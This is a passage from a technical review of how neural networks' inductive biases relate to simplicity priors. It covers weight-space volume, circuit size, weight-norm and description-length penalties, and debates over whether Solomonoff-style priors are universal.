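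Depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others, so the product is close to rank one before the learner sees any data. Alexander and colleagues proved that, when the hidden matrix has rank one and the network has no activation function, the chance of guess-and-check generalising badly falls at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the depth. The theorem also assumes suitable measurements and random weights rescaled to keep the product at a standard size. The volume hypothesis therefore fails when the network is wide enough relative to its depth and holds when it is deep enough relative to its width.

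Experiments with 5 × 5 matrices followed the same pattern. Guess-and-check got worse with width and better with depth, while gradient descent generally did well across widths and depths. Gradient descent did less well with Leaky ReLU, an activation function that the theorems do not cover. The theorem on width leaves open whether guess-and-check would recover if the permitted training error shrank as the network widened.

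These results do not contradict the theorem about narrow teachers. In that theorem's setting, weights could be exactly zero, which switched off the spare units, but in the wide factorisation every spare unit adds a little noise.

### How defenders of volume reply

Defenders of the volume hypothesis accept that gradient descent moves locally, but they expect larger regions to be easier to reach because more starting points usually lead into them. The differences in volume are also enormous. If one function fills 10^20 times as much weight space as another, a search biased against it by a factor of a million will still find it 10^14 times as often. The experiment by Teney and colleagues supports this reply, since training took their network from a complex function to a simple one.

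Over many steps, training may also come closer to sampling than a single step does. Each batch of examples gives a slightly different gradient, so the weights keep moving at random. They leave narrow regions easily but tend to stay in broad ones. If they moved between regions for long enough, the time spent in each could become proportional to its volume. The functions that fit the data would then have the same probabilities as in the Bayesian posterior that Louis (2024) describes. Actual training runs may not last long enough, and for parity the time needed can be exponential.

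Another reply is that parity has a short program but few implementations in a network. The low P(f) of parity in the Oxford group's experiments fits this, and Barak and colleagues note that the chance of a random network correlating with a parity of a few bits falls exponentially with the length of the input. This only partly defends the volume hypothesis. The theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues implies that a learner drawing networks at random needs only on the order of C examples to learn a function that a fraction 2^-C of those networks compute. *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, a talk about networks that average over all settings of their weights, presents a proof that such learners need little data for any function with a small circuit, given a suitable prior. A parity of 1,000 bits needs only about 2,000 logic gates. If the proof covers this case, a learner that truly sampled networks at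 random would learn this parity from a modest training set, which gradient descent normally cannot do.

This limits the volume hypothesis to natural data, where useful partial solutions may be common. *The subset parity learning problem* acknowledges that gradient descent and sampling may differ little within one region of weight space or for simple circuits, and that practical tasks may not require anything like parity.

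### Observations that would separate the two accounts

Differences between training runs cannot show whether the path decides which function a network learns, because randomly sampling weights that fit the data would also produce different functions in different runs. A better test would keep the network and the final training set fixed and change only the early part of training, for example by showing some examples first. The same weights would then fit the final training set in both conditions. If training samples these weights by volume, each function should appear with the same frequency in both conditions. If the path matters, the frequencies should still differ at the end of training.

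Researchers could also construct a task with two solutions, one that fills more weight space but helps only when complete, and one that fills less but has parts that help on their own. On a network small enough for guess-and-check, they could measure both volumes and compare their ratio with how often gradient descent finds each solution. The volume hypothesis predicts that gradient descent will find the larger solution more often, by about that ratio, while the low-hanging fruit argument predicts that it will find the smaller one more often.

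## The view that weight norm, circuit size and runtime are the right costs

A program's length does not depend on how long it runs. An ordinary feedforward network, however, does the same fixed amount of computation on every input, so it cannot run a short program that needs more. Some researchers therefore think that what counts as simple for a learner depends on what its hardware permits and what its training penalises.

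### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Suppose a short program scrambles a number in a complicated way. Repeating the scrambling a million times adds only about 30 bits to the program, enough for a loop and the number 1,000,000. A network has to carry out the rounds one after another in its layers, so unless the scrambling has a shortcut, the network would need far more layers than any real network has. *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, says that networks typically have about a hundred layers and therefore can't perform every computation that runs in polynomial time. Most theorists believe in a limit of this kind, though nobody has proved it.

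Some long computations fit into a few layers. A program that finds the parity of 1,000 bits one bit at a time takes about 1,000 steps, but a network can combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing after ten rounds.

The natural way to measure such a computation is by the size of its circuit, a fixed arrangement of simple operations such as AND, OR and NOT, each performed once. Turning a program into a circuit means writing out every step, so a loop that runs a million times appears a million times. Doubling the runtime roughly doubles the size of the circuit, whereas the speed prior penalizes that doubling no more than it would one extra bit of program. Circuit size therefore penalizes slow programs much more heavily.

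A small circuit always has a fairly short program. There are at most (3T²)^T circuits with T operations, so about 21,500 bits are enough to specify any circuit of 1,000 operations by its position in a list of them all. The converse is false, since the scrambling program is short but has an enormous circuit.

Engineers can loosen the limit by applying the same layers repeatedly, by letting a language model write out intermediate steps and read them back (chain of thought), or by letting it write and run code. With enough memory and no limit on the number of steps, a looped transformer can run any program. Its weights describe the body of the loop once, so running longer takes more time but no more weights.

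### From small weights to small circuits

Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, argues that training a ResNet, a network with residual connections, comes close to searching for the smallest circuit that fits the data. He accepts that the shortest program would be a better target in principle. Circuit size is a worse target mainly on tasks where the solution is a program whose runtime is long relative to its length.

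No known method finds the smallest circuit much faster than trying all of them. Jacot looks for an easier version of the problem in real-valued functions, which a circuit only has to approximate to within an error ε. The size of the circuit then grows as ε^-γ, where a larger γ means a harder function. Halving the error multiplies the size by 2^γ. From published test errors of language models, he estimates that γ is about 18, so halving the error takes about 260,000 times as many operations.

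His main discovery is that, for functions with γ above 2, the circuit for the average of many functions is larger than the circuit for a single one by at most a constant factor, however many there are. One can approximate the average by averaging a random sample of the functions. Rough approximations need only small circuits, so the sample can include many of them. The corrections that make them precise need larger circuits but change the values only slightly, so a few samples of each correction are enough. The result requires γ above 2 because the finest corrections then account for most of the circuit's size.

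The functions with small circuits therefore form a nearly convex set, meaning that a mixture of members is also a member, up to that constant. In convex problems, going downhill leads to the best solution, so gradient descent might be able to find small circuits.

To connect circuits with weights, Jacot defines a measure of complexity for a ResNet. A simplified version multiplies the size of each weight by how strongly the output responds to it, then adds up the results:

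R = Σ |weight| × |change in output per unit change in that weight|

A weight in dead code adds nothing to R. Deleting connections at random and enlarging the rest to compensate keeps the output within ε as long as about R²/ε² connections remain. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 connections, even if the network started with a billion. A network with a small R therefore has a small circuit. Conversely, one can turn a circuit into a network by replacing AND with the minimum of two numbers, OR with the maximum, and NOT with a change of sign.

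The rigorous proof uses a more complicated version of R, and the two directions do not quite match. Minimising R guarantees only a circuit whose size is at most the square of the smallest possible size, apart from some technical terms. If 1,000 operations are enough, the resulting circuit could use about a million. Jacot suspects that the gap is this large only for functions whose intermediate steps are very irregular. R also penalises abrupt changes. A tiny circuit can jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold, but a network can only approximate that jump, and a closer approximation requires a higher R.

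Engineers do not train networks to minimise R. The rigorous version is impractical to differentiate, and the simplified version lacks the proof. Jacot also leaves it to future work to show that gradient descent reaches even an approximately smallest circuit. Engineers instead commonly use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In plain gradient descent, this amounts to penalising the sum of the squared weights, regardless of each weight's effect on the output.

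The ordinary weight norm can favour something quite different from a small circuit. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) shows that minimising the weight norm of a deep ResNet with no activation function falls between minimising the rank of the matrix that the network computes and minimising its nuclear norm, a smoother relative of rank. With suitable settings, deep ResNets that do have activation functions then favour a low bottleneck rank, which is the smallest number of dimensions through which the function can pass its information. A function that reduces its input to a single number has a bottleneck rank of one, even if computing the output from that number takes a huge circuit.

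### Weight norm and program length in looped transformers

For looped networks, Tiberiu Musat's *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* relates the weight norm to program length itself. The network is a transformer that applies one block of layers over and over, while its context grows by one position at each step and serves as memory. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed number δ and stays below a fixed maximum. The theorem states that as K(f) grows,

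smallest ‖θ‖^p / δ^p ≈ K(f) / log2 K(f)

where ‖θ‖^p is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, each raised to the power p, and the minimum runs over all networks of any size that compute f. The ratio of the two sides approaches 1. The theorem holds for p = 1, which gives the L1 penalty, and for p = 2, which gives the L2 penalty used in weight decay. If every non-zero weight has the smallest possible size, δ, the left side is simply the number of non-zero weights.

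Musat proves the lower limit by turning a network into a program. Suppose the network has N non-zero weights. Units with no non-zero weights leading into them do nothing, so deleting them leaves at most roughly N units. The program lists the non-zero weights. Recording how many there are in each row of a weight matrix takes a number of bits proportional to N. The column of each weight takes another log2 N bits, and its value takes a constant number on average if the weights are all of the smallest size. The list and a fixed program that simulates transformers together take about N log2 N bits. If f has no program shorter than K(f) bits, N cannot be much smaller than K(f)/log2 K(f).

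For the upper limit, he turns a program into a network by storing its bits in the positions of the non-zero weights. A 1,024 by 1,024 matrix has 2^20 places for a single non-zero weight, so the choice of place can store 20 bits. The weight's value can always be δ and carry no information. The logarithm arises because a weight of limited precision holds only a few bits in its value but many more in its position.

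The network also has to read the matrix. One group of units marks the current row and another marks the current column, and each pass through the loop reads one entry and moves the markers. The number of weights this takes is proportional to the width of the matrix. A wider matrix stores more bits per non-zero weight but takes more weights to read, so Musat chooses a width at which the number of weights used for reading becomes negligible for long programs. A fixed set of further weights then interprets the stored program.

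For a program of 2^20 bits (128 kilobytes) with no shorter equivalent, the formula gives 2^20/20, or about 52,000 non-zero weights. This is only the leading term. At this length, the construction in the proof uses a matrix 2,622 entries wide with about 387,000 non-zero weights, and the reading mechanism adds at most 29,000 more. The construction comes within a factor of two of the formula only when programs reach around 2^44 bits, or two terabytes. The theorem describes how the norm grows with program length and is not suited to predicting the norm of a particular network.

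### Consequences for weight decay and random weights

Since a small norm implies a short program, it also limits the error on new inputs. For a network with norm N that fits n independently drawn training examples, the limit is roughly N log2 N plus a term proportional to N, all divided by n. It doesn't depend on the total number of weights. With 1,000 non-zero weights of the smallest size, the leading term is about 10,000 bits, so a limit of 10% requires at least 100,000 examples.

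Musat also proves that minimising the training loss plus a norm penalty compresses the data almost as well as possible. The compressed size is the length of a program plus the number of bits needed to encode the data with its help, and its ratio to the smallest possible size approaches 1 as tasks become more complex. The function that minimises the penalised loss may still differ from the one that compresses the data best. The penalty must also have the right strength. If the smallest possible size is 2^20 bits, each non-zero weight of size δ should add about 20 bits to the penalised loss, to match the information in the weight's position. Setting the penalty exactly would require knowing the smallest possible size in advance, but a rough guess is enough, since an error by a factor of two changes the penalty per weight by only one bit.

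These results concern the global optimum, the best solution across all weights and network sizes. They give no reason to think that gradient descent will find it. If the optimum is a short program with no useful partial solutions, such as parity on a hidden subset, training may stop far from it even with the right penalty.

The results also do not carry over to randomly drawn weights. The theorem covers only the smallest-norm implementation of each function, whereas the function prior P(f) counts all of them. Musat considers networks of growing size whose weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, which may change as the network grows. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm goes to zero.

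If the expected number of non-zero weights stays finite, almost all the networks never output anything. To produce output, a network needs at least one internal value with a non-zero weight leading into it and another leading from it to the output. A few non-zero weights scattered over a huge network almost never include such a pair. With an average of 100 non-zero weights among a billion, the chance that the network ever outputs a symbol or halts is at most 1 in 50,000.

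This does not refute the Oxford group's results, which concern networks without loops. A network with a large norm could also compute a simple function if most of its weights did not affect its output, and Musat leaves open what functions such networks tend to compute. But his theorem cannot supply the missing argument. A prior that multiplies a function's probability by a fixed factor for each unit of its smallest norm also fails, because the probabilities add up to infinity. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, while the exponent of the penalty grows only as K/log K.

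### Testing penalties on perfect networks

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) tested whether norm penalties preserve a correct solution when the search starts from one. They used small recurrent networks that predict the next symbol in strings from six artificial languages. For each language they had a network that gave exactly the right probabilities, and some of these networks were built by hand.

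Researchers have compared L1 and L2 penalties with a penalty on the number of bits needed to describe the network, including its units, connections and weights. The description-length penalty encodes each weight as a fraction, so 0.1 (1/10) takes fewer bits than the smaller weight 0.02234 (1117/50,000). A norm penalty instead penalises 0.1 more because it is larger, which allows a network to store memorised details in small weights with many digits.

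In the main experiment, a genetic algorithm repeatedly made random changes to networks and kept those with the lowest sum of training loss and penalty. The starting population included the perfect network. The table shows how much the selected network's loss on test strings exceeded the lowest possible loss.

| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty, but a size limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
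| Some a's, then equally many b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| The same, then equally many c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Matched brackets of one kind | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Matched brackets of two kinds | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| A fragment of English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

The description-length penalty did best on every language, but it did not always keep the perfect solution. For brackets of two kinds, it replaced the original 579-bit network with a 327-bit one that needed about 9 more bits to encode the training data. The total fell by 243 bits, and the test loss rose by 2%. With more training data, such errors would add more bits, and the perfect solution might have the lower total.

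When the algorithm could change only the weights and offsets, the description-length penalty still gave a perfect score on brackets of two kinds. Under the same restriction, the L1 and L2 penalties came within about 1.2% of the lowest possible loss on the three languages that need only counting, but the loss with L2 was still 11.2% above that minimum for brackets of two kinds and 39.3% above it for the fragment of English.

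Abudy and colleagues also ran gradient descent from perfect or nearly perfect weights on three of the languages. For brackets of one kind, the gap rose from 0.8% to 5.0% with L1 and 4.4% with L2, but only to 1.0% with no penalty. For equal numbers of a's and b's, the description of the weights grew from 274 bits to more than 5,500 with or without a norm penalty. They tried only one strength of penalty and one random seed, so a weaker penalty might have done less damage. The experiment shows that these norm penalties can move gradient descent away from a good solution. It doesn't show whether a description-length penalty would keep it there, because that penalty is not differentiable and could not be included.

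The results are compatible with Musat's theorem, which assumes weights of limited precision. If a small weight can be a complicated fraction, shrinking the weights doesn't necessarily shorten their description. The networks in these experiments also take only a few hundred bits to describe, while the theorem is about the limit of very long programs.

### A description-length penalty for gradient descent

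Peter Shaw and colleagues, in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, designed a differentiable description-length objective for transformers. It adds the bits needed to describe the weights to the bits needed to encode the training labels using the network. They proved that as the number of layers and the context length grow, the smallest possible total exceeds the best program's total by at most a constant.

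In their proof, extra tokens at the start of the input hold a program, and the rest of the weights act as an interpreter. The tokens after the end of the program are dead code, so they can take any values and add nothing to the description length. The layers share their weights, as in a looped network, because otherwise the description would grow with the number of layers and so with the program's runtime. The researchers also considered storing the program in the transformer's ordinary weight matrices, but in their construction the number of weights then grows as the square of the program's length, and the description length grows with it under similar methods of compression. Musat's norm avoids this because weights of zero add nothing to it.

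In the practical version, each weight has a range of likely values, not a single one. A weight takes fewer bits to describe if the network works with a wider range. Groups of weights share a prior made of several bell curves, so weights that cluster around a few common values also take few bits.

The researchers tested the objective on the parity of bit strings, with test strings longer than those in training. A network that started from weights set by hand had a description of 870 bits and was right on every test string. Networks that started from random weights also fitted the training data, but their descriptions took about 2.8 million bits and they were right on only 60.4% of the longer strings. Ordinary training without the penalty reached 56.4%. The objective therefore ranked the good solution far above the one the optimiser found, so the failure was in the search.

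Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause in a smaller network that only had to copy its input. When training started from random weights, the bell curves of the prior merged into a single broad one, so the weights no longer had common values to cluster around. They consider this one possible explanation and suggest trying other optimisers or penalties.

A small change to the task can make the search much easier. In a discussion of *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, one of the researchers describes a version of parity in which the network must also output the parity of each pair of bits, each group of four and so on. Ordinary training works on this version. With 16 bits, the network first learned the parities of groups of four and eight in its early layers and then combined them. A small circuit for parity would compute these extra outputs anyway, so requiring them barely changes its size. But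 learning each one lowers the loss on its own.

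## The dispute over whether any simplicity prior is universal

Program length, circuit size and weight norm can rank the same functions differently, and each ranking depends on a choice of language, machine or architecture. Sceptics conclude that no simplicity prior is universal. They agree that a learner needs some preference among the functions that fit its data, but deny that simplicity determines which preference is right.

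### A language for every prior

Any prior can be expressed as a preference for short descriptions. As Ebtekar and colleagues point out, a function with prior probability P can have a codeword of about −log2 P bits. One can therefore design a language that gives the shortest descriptions to whichever functions the prior favours.

In the example with 19 numbers, the identity f(x) = x and the cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 (taking remainders after division by 19) both send 4, 8 and 11 to themselves, as the data require. If the identity takes 20 bits on some reference machine and the cubic takes 40, the odds in favour of the identity are 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one. Now consider a second machine that outputs the cubic if the first bit of its input is 0, and otherwise runs the remaining bits on the first machine. It is also universal, and it makes the old programs only one bit longer. But the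 cubic now takes 1 bit and the identity takes 21, so the odds are about a million to one in favour of the cubic.

One more observation can correct this. If the function sends 15 to 15, that rules out the cubic, which gives 0, and the other programs keep the odds they had on the first machine. Over any series of observations, the second machine's total loss is at most one bit higher than the first machine's. This guarantee is much less useful to a learner that stops training after three examples. The cubic agrees with the rule on only those three inputs, so the learner would get the other sixteen wrong.

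Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, accept that for any short sequence and any finite continuation, some universal machine predicts that continuation. They consider this a problem only for short sequences, because the machine's influence fades as the data grow. Sterkenburg replies that this influence fades only if one fixes the machines before collecting the data. If one fixes the data first, the difference between two machines' description lengths "can be literally anything". Even two fixed universal predictors disagree forever on some sequences, though no computer can generate them.

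How long a sequence must be for the guarantee to be useful depends on the length of the interpreters. Suppose a source takes 50 bits to describe on one machine, and a second machine needs a 10,000-bit interpreter to run the same program. The second machine's guarantee then allows about 10,050 errors, which is more than a 1,000-bit sequence could contain. For the Oxford group's 128-bit functions, the invariance theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer one measure of complexity over another.

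### Bad priors for agents

A bad choice of machine can do lasting harm to a learner that has to act. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that puts a universal prior on all computable environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. They proved that for any computable policy, or rule for choosing actions, some universal prior makes AIXI follow that policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so.

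The prior gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves exactly like an ordinary universal mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward after the first departure. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the ordinary mixture has 1% as much weight as this environment. Departing from the policy is then worth at most 0.01/1.01, so AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. The two environments look identical until AIXI departs, so no earlier observation can change their relative weights. In one example, AIXI gets a point for each bit it predicts correctly, but the policy predicts only every third bit correctly. AIXI then averages one third of a point per bit, while random guessing would average one half.

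Ordinary prediction does not have this problem, because the learner sees the correct answer whatever it guessed. The cubic lost its lead as soon as a label contradicted it, whereas AIXI never takes the action that would reveal its mistake. More exploration helps, and Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, mention Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts on it for a while. Leike and Hutter warn that one agent designed to explore enough has to take actions that it knows will very likely be extremely harmful or dangerous.

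Training on labelled data resembles prediction more than action, so the theorem has little direct bearing on trained networks, but it shows how hard it is to exclude bad machines. One proposal is to accept a machine only if it and some standard machine have short interpreters for each other. With the 1% prior above, however, the bad machine needs only seven extra bits to run the standard machine's programs, and the interpreter in the other direction is also fairly short if the policy is simple. The proposal also leaves open which machine should be the standard, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by letting machines simulate one another at random, with shorter interpreters more likely, and looking for a stable long-run share for each machine. Leike and Hutter report that no such stable distribution exists.

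### Putnam's two conditions

Sterkenburg's main objection applies to every reference machine. Following Putnam, he holds that a universal predictor should eventually detect every pattern a computer can generate, and that a computer should be able to run the predictor. Putnam showed by construction that no predictor can meet both conditions.

Solomonoff and Levin's approach relaxes the second condition. A similar move works for ordinary programs. No computer can list exactly the functions that some program computes for every input, because one could use the list to compute another such function that isn't on it. But a computer can list all programs, including those that sometimes run forever. For probabilities, Solomonoff and Levin's approach likewise admits everything that a computer can approximate from below, with estimates that never decrease. The universal prior M belongs to this larger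 class and gives every member a fixed share of its weight.

This does not make M's predictions approximable from below. Each prediction is a ratio of two values of M, which can rise or fall as the estimates of both values rise. If a computer could approximate the predictions from below, it could write 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 passed one half, then write a 0, and repeat this forever. M would keep assigning a probability above one half to a 1 just before a 0 came, although it is supposed to predict successfully on every sequence that a computer can generate.

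Anyone using M therefore has to decide when to stop improving the estimates. If a computer can make that decision, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which fails on some computable sequences. If not, nobody can carry out the procedure. If computability is not required, Sterkenburg sees no reason to prefer M to a weighted average of all computable probability distributions, which succeeds on the same sequences and is easier to interpret.

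Defenders often treat M as an ideal that practical methods can approach by allowing longer programs and more computing time. Sterkenburg objects that every predictor a computer can run approximates M for some choice of universal machine and resource limits. Saying that a neural network approximates Solomonoff induction therefore doesn't narrow down how it predicts unless one also specifies the machine and the limits.

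He also doubts that the universal prior succeeds because it favors short programs. Generating programs with a biased coin gives exactly the same family of priors, if the machine also changes. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, a program of ten heads has a probability of 35%, and a program of two tails has 1%. The longer program gets more weight, but the prior is still universal, because its guarantees require only that every source has some fixed share of the weight.

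### What the comparison adds to a measured bias

Sterkenburg applies this argument to the finding by Mingard, Rees and colleagues that simple functions dominate the function prior of random networks. They described their compression-based measure of complexity as a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting and possibly significant. But he thinks calling this prior a proxy for "the" universal simplicity prior adds little and may not even mean anything. In his view, the finding identifies one particular bias, and researchers still have to work out which kinds of data it suits.

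The parity results in Mingard's thesis support him. Parity has a very short program, so networks should generalise well on it if their prior is Solomonoff's, but they did badly. The Oxford group's predictions about trained networks also used only the measured prior and the training data, so their accuracy doesn't depend on the comparison with Solomonoff's prior. The comparison still helped produce the research, because reasoning like that of the coding theorem led the group to expect a simplicity bias.

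### Why data cannot supply the first bias

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that simplicity depends on the language, but ask how a learner could justify any bias at all. The No Free Lunch theorems show that no learner predicts unseen answers better than chance when averaged over all possible functions. A standard recommendation from learning theory is to choose a small class of functions, which is unlikely to fit the data by luck. In the example, there are 19² = 361 functions of the form ax + b and 130,321 polynomials of degree up to three, which seems to favour f(x) = x.

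But the cubic also belongs to a class of 361 functions, those of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. The two classes are equally small, and in each the first two observations determine a and b. The resulting function then correctly predicts the third observation, which would happen by luck only one time in 19. The second class looks contrived because its first two terms come from the cubic, but someone who already preferred cubics of this kind could say the same about the first. A preference for low degree does not work in general either. Rounding down to a multiple of ten is a simple rule, but it gives 0 for ten of the inputs, so no polynomial of degree below ten can express it.

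Ebtekar and colleagues show that learning the right bias from earlier tasks runs into the same problem. If we number the tasks and treat the function that solved each one as the answer for that number, then predicting the next function is a learning problem like the original, and each of the 19^19 functions remains possible in equally many ways.

They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature computes a fixed function, and it survives a day only if it returns that day's number unchanged. If every function is equally common at the start, only one in 19 of the creatures that survive the numbers 4, 8 and 11 survives a new number on the fourth day. Selection helps with new numbers only if some functions were more common from the beginning. Sterkenburg accepts this, so the disagreement is over whether there is still a special reason to prefer one bias.

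### Measuring length from what the learner already has

Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring programs that are short given everything the learner already knows. The text of *Hamlet* is long to write out, but a single command can download it, and the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough for someone who owns a copy. They call the available information q and define M^q(x) as the probability that a random program with access to q produces an output starting with x.

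Their theorem compares this predictor with any rival p, on any data x:

loss of M^q − loss of p ≤ I_q(p : x) + constant

Here I_q(p : x) is the number of bits that the rival's code saves in describing the data when q is already available. Suppose describing the data takes 6,000 bits with q alone and 5,200 bits with both q and the rival's code. The rival's advantage is then at most about 800 bits, even if its code is a million bits long. The usual bound depends on the length of the rival's code and would allow an advantage of a million bits.

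A second theorem shows that if an r-bit program generates the code for a rival to M^q, with or without random numbers, that code contains on average at most about r bits of information about the data beyond what q provides. An engineer who wants to beat M^q by a wide margin therefore needs relevant information that is missing from q, and if she already has it, she can add it to q.

### Does background information replace the reference machine?

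The proposal answers part of the sceptics' case. The machine with the cubic built in was a problem because anyone could choose it. A learner cannot choose its background so freely, since q consists of the files, libraries and past data it has. A rival that happens to contain the right answer is not an objection either, if nobody could have found that rival without already knowing the answer.

However, the choice of background has the same effect as the choice of machine. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that any finite q can be built into another universal machine, and that their method is then ordinary Solomonoff induction on that machine. If one learner's background contains a note with the cubic on it, the cubic has a short description for that learner but may not have one for another. The theorem gives both learners the same guarantee relative to their own backgrounds, but it does not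 determine which of them will be right about input 0. Ebtekar and colleagues concede that M^q may predict badly, and claim only that no realistic alternative would do much better.

The constant in the theorem also still depends on the machine that reads q. They suggest that people agree on one machine, chosen to keep such constants small and to be accessible from physics. This is a reasonable convention, but a sceptic can ask which language we should use to measure whether the constants are small, just as with the short interpreters.

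How the learner uses its background also matters. Suppose it has seen a million zeros. If it treats them as the beginning of the sequence it is predicting, it becomes almost certain that the next bit is 0. If it stores them in q and starts a new sequence, it still gives a 1 a substantial probability, since the new sequence might follow a different pattern. Treating the zeros as part of the sequence is better for the total loss over all sequences, while storing them in q gives a separate guarantee for each new sequence.

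The theorem applies only to logarithmic loss. If one counts wrong guesses instead, Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which M^q predicts every bit wrong. On 1,000 such bits, at least one of the rules "always guess 0" and "always guess 1" makes at most 500 errors. Both rules are so short that their code contains almost no information about the data, so the bound fails for this way of counting. No computer with access only to q can generate the sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues suspect that a modified bound would cover such cases.

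M^q also has unlimited computing time. A short program that takes longer than the age of the universe to run counts as accessible, and so does the key of a pseudorandom function if enough search would reveal it from the data. Trained networks have neither advantage. Predicting what a network will learn would require knowing which background its architecture and starting weights correspond to, and the theorem does not determine this. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest using common computing operations as the background for an untrained network, and the training data or the weights for a pretrained one. They leave open whether the bias in weight space extends to all short programs. Finding out requires measuring particular networks, which Sterkenburg also recommends.

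### Training on the outputs of random programs

Another line of research tries to train a universal prior into a network. Grau-Moya and colleagues generated random programs in a minimal language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the next symbol of the output. The training data comprised 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols. In theory, a network that minimises its average loss on such data must make the same predictions as a Bayesian whose prior is the distribution of the programs. After training, the network's weights stay fixed, and it infers which programs could be producing a sequence from the symbols seen so far, which is called in-context learning.

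The researchers first tested the idea on a simpler family of random sources, for which they could calculate the best possible predictions. The largest transformer and the largest LSTM, an older recurrent design, came close to this optimum. No one can calculate the optimum for random programs, so the researchers compared the networks with a loose upper limit on the optimal loss, based on shortened versions of the programs that generated the data. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit. Larger networks did best, and loss rose with program length. Without further training, transformers also became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

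Ebtekar and colleagues describe a later paper by Cowsik and colleagues, *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), in which the generator of random programs evolves together with the network during training.

The prior in these experiments comes from the training data, so the same network would have learned to expect different patterns if the programs had come from a different distribution. Grau-Moya and colleagues changed the distribution by giving the instructions unequal probabilities, because this produced 137 times as many interesting programs. They proved that a prior of this kind is still universal, since it equals the ordinary prior on some other machine. This is convenient for engineers, but it also supports the sceptics, because a prior's universality does not determine what the network should expect.

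Success at this task is therefore weak evidence about the bias of untrained weights. Grau-Moya and colleagues assume unlimited data in their theory, and note that this makes the network's own bias less relevant. In practice, the 64 million training sequences are a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^315 possible ones, since each sequence has 256 symbols and each symbol can take 17 values. Ebtekar and colleagues infer that the networks must have some suitable bias of their own, because many functions would fit the training sequences and fail on new ones. The experiments do not isolate this bias, but results on sequences longer than those in training give some indication of it. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, transformers usually predicted poorly, while LSTMs trained on the same data did much better. Grau-Moya and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the way transformers encode the position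 of each symbol.

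## Experiments comparing trained networks with randomly sampled ones

If gradient descent finds solutions in proportion to the volume of weight space they occupy, a trained network should do about as well on new inputs as a random draw from all the networks that fit the training data. Guess-and-check makes such draws by sampling random weights until a network fits. If both methods use the same architecture, data and distribution of starting weights, any consistent difference in accuracy must come from gradient descent.

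### The cost of guessing

If randomly sampled networks answered yes or no by coin flip, about one in 2^n would fit n labelled examples. That is one in 65,536 for 16 examples and one in 4.3 billion for 32. With ten classes instead of two, fitting 30 examples would take about 10^30 draws, or 30 trillion years at a billion draws per second.

Real networks can do better than these odds, because random networks that fit the first few examples often get the next one right too. If such networks classify 80% of new images correctly, about 80% of them also fit one more training example, so the expected number of draws rises by a quarter. If the accuracy stays at 80%, a hundred more examples multiply the number of draws by about five billion. The number of draws grows exponentially with the number of examples unless the networks that fit make almost no errors on new images.

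For an easy task, the number of draws needed grows slowly enough to allow somewhat larger training sets. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) used guess-and-check with up to 128 images of the handwritten digits 0 and 7. Labeling that many images correctly by coin flips would take about 3 × 10^38 tries. The paper's main experiments stopped at 32 handwritten digits or 24 photographs. To use more data or more classes, researchers have to estimate the result of random sampling in some other way.

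### How often training reaches each function

The Oxford group's explanation of generalisation relied on a 2018 assumption that gradient descent finds each function about as often as random sampling would. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They counted two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to a chosen set of test images. In each experiment they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starting weights, usually stopping each one as soon as it got all the training examples right, and recorded how often each function appeared.

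For the other half of the comparison, the researchers replaced guess-and-check with an approximation. As a random network's layers get wider, its outputs on any fixed set of images approach a joint normal distribution, known as a Gaussian process. This let them estimate the probability of each set of test labels, given the training labels, without sampling any networks.

The two sets of probabilities agreed closely for several kinds of network, several variants of gradient descent, and data that included handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews. Under random sampling, the probabilities of functions that fit the training data varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. A tiny group of simple, accurate functions had the highest probabilities, and training mostly found functions from this group. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the parameter-function map is the main reason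 networks generalise. They described the effects of gradient descent, such as those of changing the batch size, as second-order.

Agreement across hundreds of orders of magnitude can hide differences that matter for accuracy. If one accurate function accounts for 50% of trained networks but only 5% of random ones, its two probabilities differ by a factor of ten, which is hardly visible on that scale. For one of their two loss functions, the researchers also calculated sampling probabilities only for functions that training had already found, so they could have missed a function that is common among random networks but rare among trained ones.

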